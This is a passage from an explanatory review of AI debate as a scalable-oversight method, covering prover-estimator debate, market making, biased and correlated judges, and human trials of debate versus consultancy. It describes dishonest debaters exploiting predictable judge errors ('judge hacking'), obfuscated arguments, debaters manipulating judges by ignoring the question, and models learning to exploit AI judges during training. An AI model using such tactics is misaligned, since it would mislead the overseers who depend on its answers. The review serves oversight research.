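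This has to hold even if the errors are correlated in the most damaging way. Suppose 60 out of 90 studies show that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to remove that majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, this can happen at most 4% of the time, so ρ is 4. In the chain of 100 steps, a 1% chance of error per step could make the conclusion wrong every time, so ρ is 100.

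The main theorem shows that if Alice tells the truth, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can earn at least a fixed minimum reward on average, however much computing power Bob has. If her argument is unstable, she may lose that reward even though her answer is true. If she lies, Bob can keep her average reward close to zero using only somewhat more computation than she does, whether or not her argument is stable.

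These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular one. Developers can at least check whether training has worked by comparing Alice's average reward with a known threshold.

Bob's workload stays manageable only if Alice makes few subclaims at a time. Doubling the subclaims per split from five to ten multiplies the theorem's limit on his computation by about 65,000. The theorem also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof constructs this strategy using the right answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find a good strategy some other way.

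Bob also needs to know what Alice knows. Irving explains that the two should be the same model or very similar ones, in a discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a simplified account of the method. If Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

Barnes, replying to the same post, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. *Debate update* had asked how to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and fragile, and the new method rejects both. Barnes noted that the method rules out proofs in which every step has to be right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the new method for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

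Barnes sees two other reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because a debater who knows the truth can usually find a short, stable argument for it. Researchers might also find rules for telling whether the debaters could have found a flaw if there were one. For example, a mathematician can often tell quickly whether a step in the proof about the RSA test is right, but has no similar way to tell which range contains a factor.

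Brown-Cohen and Irving think stable arguments are most likely to exist where many independent pieces of evidence support a claim. But the judge may not know whether the evidence really is independent. For example, sixty studies could all be wrong because they rely on the same faulty measurement.

### What later work has added

The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026. That October, Li and colleagues published the simpler method in which Bob challenges claims at random. It handles the same class of stable problems, and its guarantee applies to each question, not just to an average over many.

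*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reports that a judge can reach the right verdict by inspecting only a very small part of a debate. A judge who does this still depends on the debaters to find the error.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models with prover-estimator debate. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and more capable AI models took the place of the human judge. Training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In one sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

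Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory without giving models a signal they can learn from. They argue that small models aren't the only cause of the failure, but their experiment can't settle that, because the debates were shallow and the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. None of the tests contained a deliberately hidden error, so the failure is also little evidence about whether the method would defeat obfuscated arguments once models had learned to play.

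### Training on a belief that has stopped changing

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger proposes a method that aims to find what a person would believe after hearing every relevant argument, without using opposing debaters. One model, the forecaster, predicts what a person will eventually think about a question. A second model, the arguer, looks for something to tell the person that would change the forecast as much as possible. The forecaster then makes a new prediction, and the two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing.

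Training rewards the forecaster for predicting the person's final opinion, and the arguer for how far each argument moves the forecast. For the ice-cube question, the forecaster might start by giving an 80% probability that the person will say the level rises. The arguer explains how floating ice displaces water, and the forecast falls to 10%. If no later argument changes that forecast, training teaches the forecaster to predict 10% from the start. Developers then use the forecaster without the arguer.

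Hubinger compares the forecast to the price in a betting market where traders can influence the outcome. A stable price already reflects anything the traders could do to change the outcome. A stable forecast should likewise reflect every argument that could change the person's mind, including arguments nobody has made yet.

If the method worked perfectly, we would learn what the idealised judge believes. That would prove the belief true only if such a judge is always right. In practice, "every relevant argument" can only mean every argument the models can find.

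One commenter liked the proposal's simplicity but warned that a belief can stop changing without being correct. An obfuscated argument could cause this. If the arguer has persuaded the person with a 1,000-step argument and neither model can find the flawed step, the forecast may settle on a false answer even though a decisive objection exists.

False beliefs can also support one another. Hubinger suggested that the arguer could cite the forecaster's own predictions, so that a person who can add only two numbers could sum a longer list by adding the forecaster's totals for each half. The commenter replied with a circular example in which the arguer defends "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the forecaster's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defends "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Both sums are false, but each follows from the other. If the sums were much longer, the person might be able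 to check that they are consistent but not that either is right.

The commenter thought that circles like this might not matter in practice, because people can usually check a claim in many ways, and every check would have to fail in the same way. A commenter on *Debate update* was less hopeful about disputes between people with different worldviews, arguing that wrong beliefs often come in sets, and that each one explains away the evidence against the others.

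Hubinger accepts that the forecast could settle on a false belief because the person finds false arguments more convincing than true ones. He hopes to reduce this risk with cross-examination and tools that inspect a model's internal workings. These could expose a claim that a model makes but internally represents as false. They could not expose an error that no model has detected.

In other cases, the forecast may never settle, because the arguer can always find something that changes the person's mind, even when the person is right. Suppose someone correctly believes that 100 numbers add up to about 1,000. The arguer picks two of the largest, 20 and 30, and claims to have picked them at random, which suggests a total of 2,500. Hubinger replies that a misleading argument won't benefit the arguer in the long run if another argument can undo its effect, since the forecaster will learn to predict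 the correction. But this requires the person to find the correction more convincing than the original argument.

Some questions also take far longer to settle than any training session. Another commenter imagines asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about that for more than three centuries and still disagree. A forecaster trained on questions people settle in an afternoon would have little basis for predicting what that person would finally believe.

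## What happens when the judge makes predictable mistakes?

An obfuscated argument can defeat a judge who assesses each step correctly. Judges also make mistakes, which are more dangerous when a debater can predict them. Random errors, such as misreading a table or losing concentration, vary from judge to judge. Systematic errors are ones that people tend to make in the same way, as many do on the bat-and-ball problem. A debater can't predict when a judge will lose concentration, but it can learn which arguments mislead people and keep using them.

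### What more judges can fix

Adding judges helps against random errors, as it did when three teams checked each section of the contract. Suppose 101 people judge a claim independently, each is right 60% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance rises from 1.5 for one person to more than 45 for the majority.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes how later writers used theorems like it to argue for democracy. But the result depends on conditions that Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei state in *Who Reviews The Reviewers*. The reviewers must be independent, and each must be right at least half the time.

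By the same arithmetic, a majority vote does worse than a single judge when each judge is wrong more often than not. If each of the 101 judges is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding judges makes a wrong verdict even more likely.

Judges rarely make their mistakes independently. Suppose 101 judges vote independently on some questions, but on others a shared cue, such as a confident tone, determines every vote, so the judges are all right or all wrong.

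| Questions on which a shared cue decides every vote | Majority right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 2% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 79% | 21% |
| All | 60% | 40% |

Correlation brings both figures back towards the accuracy of a single judge. It removes much of the benefit of a large panel of good judges and limits the harm a large panel of bad ones can do.

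Judges who are right 60% of the time on average may also be much more accurate on some questions than on others. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are ordinary and the rest are misleading, meaning that the obvious answer is wrong. If each judge is right 70% of the time on the ordinary questions and 20% of the time on the misleading ones, the average is 60%. A majority of 101 judges will be right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so it will be right about 80% of the time. Adding another thousand judges wouldn't improve on that. If a debater can steer the discussion towards the misleading questions, the majority's accuracy falls close to zero.

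### Competing to persuade

One critic of debate compares it to an efficient market. Competition drives the price of a good down to the cost of producing one more, but this doesn't mean that people buy what is good for them. If customers expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get, factories will make more lollipops to meet the extra demand. Competition will still keep the price at the cost of producing one more, but people will buy too many lollipops.

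Skilled debaters likewise choose the argument most likely to persuade their judge. If the judge is biased, that argument may be false. The critic concludes that good enough debaters will exploit any difference between what is true and what persuades.

But the opponent gets to reply, so a bias helps a liar only if the judge finds the false argument more convincing than the best correction. For example, a judge who is too impressed by confident speakers might still change their mind when someone points out an arithmetic error. The critic accepts that cases where the false argument still wins could be too rare to matter, but thinks this unlikely given what we know about human psychology.

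One reader replied that perhaps half the trouble with public argument comes from people's social goals, which might distract a judge less. The reader also suggested rejecting proposals too complicated for people to understand, and cited the researcher Eric Drexler's recommendation to train an adviser on how good the results would be if people took its advice. The adviser would then gain nothing by making its advice more persuasive. But somebody would have to assess the results, and debate is meant for cases where supervisors find that hard.

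Another reader, more pessimistic than the critic, expects debaters to get better at defending both true and false claims as they become more capable. On a question as complex as whether a piece of AI software is safe to run, what they argue would then depend mostly on something other than the truth.

Some evidence suggests that arguments aimed at known biases do win. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers had one debater use such arguments. Judges sided with that debater in 121 (62%) of the 196 verdicts that came with a written explanation. This figure doesn't show how often the arguments won for a false answer. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, although the numbers were small.

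AI judges have biases too. In 14 of 20 sets of results that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70% of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted. More capable judges are less biased, but they still have biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two answers reversed a small model's verdict 32% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for a stronger family of models.

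*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that if AI agents do safety research, training will concentrate their errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

### One mistake can be enough

Debates like the one about the eight numbers narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it, so one predictable mistake at that last step can decide the debate. Suppose the judge always thinks that 7 and 4 make 12, but adds every other pair correctly.

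Alice now loses if she gives the true total, 44. She splits it correctly each time, but Bob challenges her claim that 7 and 4 make 11, and the judge rules against her. If she says 45 instead, she can give the halves as 22 and 23, then split 23 into 11 and 12. The only false claim left for Bob to challenge is that 7 and 4 make 12, and the judge agrees with it.

Testing this judge on random pairs of digits from 1 to 9 would show an error rate of about 2.5%. But a random list of eight digits has about a 10% chance of containing the pair the judge gets wrong, a list of 128 has about an 80% chance, and a list of 1,024 almost certainly contains it. To exploit the mistake, Alice must know about it and be able to steer the debate to it, and Bob must have no other false claim to attack.

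Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win this kind of narrowing debate. They argue that a low average error rate isn't enough, because judges must be reliable on any claim a dishonest debater could steer towards. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes the problem in practice, with models learning to exploit an AI judge during training.

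The debate about the sum did reproduce what this judge would have concluded alone, since someone who thinks that 7 and 4 make 12 will get 45 when adding all eight numbers. Irving describes debate and amplification as faster ways to do a very large computation that consults people at many points. If people's systematic errors would spoil the full computation, doing it faster doesn't help unless the rules of the debate also protect against those errors. Irving is particularly concerned about using these methods for automated safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

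Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) objects that debate needs human answers to be correct and unbiased. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists "good human input" among the conditions for debate to work. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, May 2026) names biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. The other four are disputed values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise.

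### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a rule that doesn't need perfect judges. The rule assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total, and replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes.

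Bob could use this ability to correct the judge's belief about 7 and 4. But he could also replace a right answer with a wrong one when Alice is telling the truth. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold with errors in any fraction ε of the answers.

In the earlier example, 60 of 90 studies show that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. For simplicity, assume that only people's answers about these studies count towards Bob's limit. If he may overrule 10% of the answers, he can take away nine of Alice's studies, which leaves her with 51 of the 90, still a majority. If he may overrule 20%, he can take away 18, which leaves her with 42, and she loses. The rule doesn't require the judges' mistakes to be independent, because it lets Bob put them wherever they do the most damage.

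It isn't clear whether the limit on the judge's errors should apply to the questions people normally face or to the ones trained debaters bring to a judge. A judge who is wrong about 1% of everyday questions could be wrong about most of the questions in debates if debaters have learned to aim for that 1%. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still be assuming a limit on how many the judge gets wrong.

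A commenter pointed out a problem with counting over a very wide range of questions. The 90 studies are a tiny fraction of everything people could be asked about, so Bob could overrule all of them. The commenter's own example was a judge who knows whether any computer program will ever stop. Bob could rewrite every answer relevant to one program without coming near his limit, and Alice would find it very hard to win unless she could prove her answer without the judge.

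The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to get more accurate answers from teams of experts with plenty of time, at least for some questions. Another was to raise ε until the AI system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. This finds the most protection against mistakes that the system can have while still making progress, but people may make more mistakes than that value of ε allows.

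Bob's list of overruled answers would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Software would reset Cliff after every reply and test him on random questions to check that he wasn't rejecting too many. Both debaters would know how Cliff would answer. But Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal before the debate began, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

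### Would a diverse jury be harder to exploit?

Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest diverse juries as a remedy. Suppose three judges are adding digits, and each always gets one pair wrong, but a different pair. Alice could exploit the error of any judge who decided alone, but the majority always adds correctly. This works only if the judges differ on the mistakes that a debater might target.

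So far, researchers have found that AI judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula shows why a bigger panel wouldn't help much. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation, c, then:

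effective number of votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × c)

Nine judges are worth two votes if c is about 0.44. With the same correlation, 101 judges would be worth only about 2.3.

Panels made from a single model do worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that the judges' errors in these panels correlate at 0.94 to 0.97 for one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Mixing families didn't make the errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes.

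Nobody had trained a debater to mislead those panels. A trained debater would look for the errors that most of the judges share, so a modest correlation between judges' errors on ordinary questions doesn't show that a jury is safe from being misled. A human jury with members from many countries and professions may still contain a majority who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata also leave open how a jury should reach its decision, including whether its members should deliberate and whether more confident judges should have more weight. UK AISI has asked whether more confident judges should have more weight in training. Deliberation can spread errors as well as correct them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that discussion among AI judges can amplify their biases, and in the experiments of Carro and colleagues, discussion helped AI panels only when they combined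 different models.

Better ways of combining scores can limit the influence of a few bad judges. A single corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average by any amount, but *RoPoLL* presents a method that works even if up to half the panel is corrupted. The method can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares.

Shared errors can also make a unanimous verdict weaker evidence than a nearly unanimous one. *When consensus acquits* examines a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous guilty vote freed the defendant. Such a rule can make sense if something might have influenced all the judges at once. Suppose 11 judges each accept 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, independently, except that one false claim in 20 contains a trick that fools everybody. A true claim is then over 25,000 times as likely as a false one to be accepted by nine or ten judges. It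 is about 1.7 times as likely to be accepted by all 11, because they unanimously accept about 9% of true claims and 5% of false ones.

### When the judge believes nothing false

Overruling judges and adding more of them are both ways to deal with judges' false beliefs. But Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* that a judge who believes only true things could still reward something other than the right answer.

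Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and Alice answers "4". Bob ignores the question and describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. He argues convincingly that rewarding his answer would be best for the world. The judge is instructed to choose the better answer to the question, but a judge who cares about consequences may choose Bob's.

The judge has already read Bob's plan and can use it whoever wins. Rewarding Bob matters because training will then produce more answers like his. Collman compares this to a judge in a burning building asking when to have lunch. One debater says one o'clock and the other points out the fire. Most judges would want to encourage such warnings.

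Bob could give the answer as well as the plan. But if answers have a maximum length, answering the question leaves him less room for something more valuable. Collman expects debaters to move in this direction gradually as they become more capable, at first clarifying or extending the question and eventually ignoring it. Developers could then no longer guide training by choosing the questions. Debaters could also search through many more possible answers to find one that exploits the judge's biases, such as an exciting plan to save the world that wouldn't work.

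The judge in the example knows that 2 + 2 is 4 and that Bob hasn't answered the question, but the verdict still trains the model to prefer Bob's answer to Alice's. Measuring how often the judge's beliefs are true wouldn't reveal the problem, because we can no longer infer from the verdict what the judge believes about the question.

Collman considers several fixes:

- **Discard the answers that a human judges**, and show people only answers from debates with an AI judge trained to predict human verdicts. Bob can still argue that the human's verdict will improve future answers.
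- **Choose a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences.** A capable debater might talk the judge out of this, and Collman wouldn't want a system to rely on such inflexible values.
- **Add an advocate for following the rules.** If a persuasive case for the rules existed, good debaters would expect it and answer the question in the first place. At best, the advocate would sometimes rescue a debate.
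- **Allow only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.** This should largely work in practice, but it excludes many questions, and sometimes the only safe answer is that the question rests on a misunderstanding.

Collman also expects less trouble when each judge sees only a small part of the debate. Such a judge might read the conclusion that they should break the rules, but not the argument for it.

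One objection is that the judge could follow the rules now and ask for Bob's plan later. Collman replies that delay can do great harm when the information might prevent a catastrophe, and that a capable debater could persuade the judge of this. Collman is at least 99% confident that the argument holds for perfect debaters and judges who care about consequences, but is less sure how much it matters in practice, giving a 70% probability that the problem has no trivial fix and that developers can't safely ignore it.

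One commenter said they would choose "4" and still read Bob's plan with interest. They also argued that if rewarding such answers is harmful, a rational judge would realise this and refuse, so the harm depends on debaters being able to manipulate the judge. Collman agreed that manipulation was part of the problem, but replied that ignoring the question would sometimes be the right choice. If Bob won without answering, developers would therefore struggle to tell whether the judge had a good reason or had been tricked.

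## Do human judges become more accurate after hearing a debate?

Researchers usually test whether debate helps human judges by choosing questions with known answers, hiding those answers from the judges, and counting how often the judges get them right. Judges have usually been more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, but often no more accurate than when they answer without hearing any arguments.

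### The first trials

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI began by having two people debate in statements of up to 350 characters. Online workers read the transcripts and chose an answer. The team wanted to know whether the workers did better than they had before reading anything, and better than after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers hurried through the task, so the team switched to very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably.

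The team then aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. Dishonest debaters often broke a puzzle down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking such an account than when they gave their own explanation first. Barnes and colleagues gave no accuracy figures, so their trials don't show how often debates fail.

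The first figures came from *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to answer a two-choice question about a science fiction story of around 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. For each answer, a professional writer who had read the whole story picked out one to three short passages and wrote an argument. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if the answer was wrong.

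| What the judge had for 90 seconds | Accuracy, across three groups of questions |
|---|---|
| The story | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| The story and the chosen passages | 72.3% to 74.0% |
| The story, the passages and the arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

The passages helped, but the arguments did not. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some because the arguments had misled them.

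The two writers never replied to each other, so nobody pointed out the errors in the wrong argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a written rebuttal to each argument. They also gave judges five minutes and kept only the best 16 of the 32 they had hired. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and passages alone, 72.8% after also reading the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

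Judges could also decline to answer. When the scoring only mildly discouraged guessing, they answered wrongly in about 17% of cases without arguments and about 20% with them, and more of their errors were confident when they had seen arguments. When the scoring made it sensible to answer only if they were at least 75% sure, the extra errors disappeared.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested judges who couldn't read the story at all. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its student debating team, who took turns debating and judging. The questions were hard ones about science fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose, which the software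 marked as genuine.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, which slightly lowered their score. In the consultancy sessions, one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with OpenAI's GPT-4 arguing instead of humans.

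With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With GPT-4 there was no such gap, and judges were right 78% of the time when two copies debated and 80% when one copy acted as a consultant.

GPT-4 did well as a consultant partly because it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. It convinced judges of the right answer 74% of the time and of the wrong one only 13% of the time, so a judge's agreement had a likelihood ratio of 5.7. Human consultants convinced judges of the wrong answer 40% of the time. Judges' overall accuracy with them was 74%, which implies that they convinced judges of the right answer about 88% of the time, for a likelihood ratio of only 2.2. Human consultants were more persuasive than GPT-4 for both right and wrong answers, but a judge's agreement with them was much weaker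 evidence that the answer was right.

Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule that penalized judges for confident mistakes and long sessions. A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer 50% would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, so by this measure judges in consultancies would have done better on average by giving each answer 50% without hearing the consultant.

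Michael and colleagues also examined why judges made mistakes. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, and in a quarter of them the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could respond to the opening statements. The researchers think better debaters and better-trained judges would avoid many of these mistakes. But they note that better debaters would also defend wrong answers better, and that their own debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would have worked.

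*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a gap with AI debaters too. The study used the same kind of question and again hid the story from the judges. Each debater was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 versions of every argument, and a second copy picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Software checked every quotation against the story. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

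| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. They were more accurate when they were more confident. In the debates they only read, judges were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. If overall accuracy was 88%, they were right on about 77% of the rest.

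Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, using AI models as judges. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Choosing the most convincing of 16 arguments is a mild form of the selection that training for approval would apply, and its effect on accuracy here depended on whether the model had an opponent.

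### Better judgement or better evidence?

Suppose the question is why a captain turned the ship around, and one sentence on page 12 says that the fuel had run out. The honest debater quotes the sentence, the software confirms that the quote is genuine, and the judge picks the right answer. The debate helped mainly by finding the sentence, and the judge hardly had to weigh one argument against another.

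Hidden-text experiments favour debate because the judge starts with almost no information, a debater who has read the whole text wants to supply the decisive passage, and nobody can forge one. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, quotations alone accounted for the whole improvement. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out.

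The amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. In Michael and colleagues' study, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better after debates. The two formats also differed in who chose the passages. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the passage that contradicts their answer, but an opponent in a debate will quote it. This advantage is useful for questions about long documents. It gives us less reason to expect that debate will help with a physics puzzle or a safety plan, where there may be no decisive sentence to quote.

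*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of questions, with AI models as judges. It used 128 questions from each of nine collections, covering reading, mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and pictures. The debaters were Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine collections. On three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Debate also beat the judge answering alone on those three, but it didn't match a judge who could read the article. On the other six, the debaters had no private information, and judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from a debate. Kenton and colleagues say that these results fall short of strong evidence for debate. They suggest that judging a debate may be an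 unfamiliar task for models because developers have mostly trained them to answer questions directly.

They also call consultancy a weak comparison, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. The human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment convinced judges of about 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If those consultants had argued for the right answer 90% of the time instead of 50%, and the judges had responded in the same way, the judges would have been right about 85% of the time, slightly more than the 84% they achieved after debates. An adviser who is wrong half the time is a reasonable stand-in for a model that has learned to deceive, but doesn't resemble most people's experience of AI advice.

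Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The judge was just as convinced when the adviser chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so the judge's conviction was no evidence that the answer was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge did a little worse on the adviser's right answers and much better on its wrong ones.

The comparison is also fairer if the judge sees a case for each answer but the two sides can't reply to each other. Any further gain from a debate must then come from the replies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that researchers who tried this found it was their strongest comparison condition. A judge may get much of the benefit of debate from hearing that there is another side.

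### Judges who already have an opinion

Readers of an unfamiliar science fiction story have no reason to prefer either answer, but on many real questions people have made up their minds before the debate begins. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 to find such judges. They chose 34 who held mainstream scientific views and 34 who were sceptical of those views.

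These 68 people judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They first said whether the claim was true and how sure they were. Then either two copies of GPT-4o (a debate) or one copy (a consultancy) argued with them for three rounds, citing sources the researchers had supplied. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancies.

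Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Consultancy raised the sceptical judges' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, 46 of 76 mainstream judges gave it up, compared with 25 of 64 sceptical judges.

Rahman and colleagues report their consultancy results in enough detail to calculate how strongly a judge's agreement indicates that a claim is true. Judges ended up agreeing with 183 of the 218 consultants who were right (84%) and 144 of the 230 who were wrong (63%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.34. If a claim had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, a judge's agreement with the consultant raises that to 57%.

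The advisers still had sources that the judges hadn't read, so better evidence may again explain some of the gain from debate. Carro and colleagues gave their AI debaters no special documents for topics that included mirror life. Their human experiments involved a total of 507 non-experts, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy. Participants chose between two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of argument in turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

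In one debate, the debaters disagreed about what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One said the government had banned them over American territory, which kept Concorde off lucrative routes. The other said the government had paid for research and given up, and that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this immediately, but other judges have to decide which debater is making things up, because neither can produce a software-verified quotation.

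Of the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Of the 80 people who heard a single adviser, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards. Sixteen switched to the right statement, and 18 switched to the wrong one.

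We can compare the two studies by separating the people who began with the right answer from those who began with the wrong one.

| Experiment and format | Of those who began wrong, share who ended right | Of those who began right, share who ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
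| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, was at least as good as debate at changing the minds of judges who were wrong. But far fewer judges gave up a right answer after a debate, presumably because a debater was defending it. This effect is more useful for training than correcting mistakes is, since it lowers the false acceptance rate.

The table also shows that guessing again doesn't explain the result of Carro and colleagues. The debate group started with unusually low accuracy, and a group that has guessed badly tends to do better when it guesses again. But people who were only guessing again would have switched away from right answers as often as from wrong ones, and the debate group didn't.

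Some of the answers are less certain than in the reading experiments, because the researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA and no experts in the relevant fields checked them.

### Did judges learn about the subject?

A judge might pick the right statement because one debater seemed more competent, without learning anything about supersonic aircraft. To test this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. After reading about the 1970s policy, for example, someone might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

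Before the debate, 50.6% of these participants answered a question on the topic correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the new question correctly. Among those who started with a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 31% to 48%. Among those who started with a true one, it went from 73% to 71%.

Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, because final accuracy was almost the same as when people answered the question they had read about. But the 58.4% is not clearly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the comparison doesn't show that they did equally well. The researchers also told the debaters to keep to one general position on each topic, so in a debate about a ban on Concorde, the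 debaters stated outright that Concorde had flown. Ordinary debates might reveal less about related questions.

### What one verdict is worth

Suppose you know that someone has read one of these debates and chosen the first statement, but you know nothing else about the question. If judges are equally reliable whichever statement is true, an accuracy of 57.6% gives their verdict this likelihood ratio:

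0.576 ÷ 0.424 ≈ 1.36

If both statements seemed equally likely beforehand, you should be 57.6% sure of the one the judge chose. If you were already 80% sure of the first statement, the judge's agreement should raise that to about 84%, and disagreement should lower it to about 75%, so a single verdict should rarely change your mind about something you had reason to believe.

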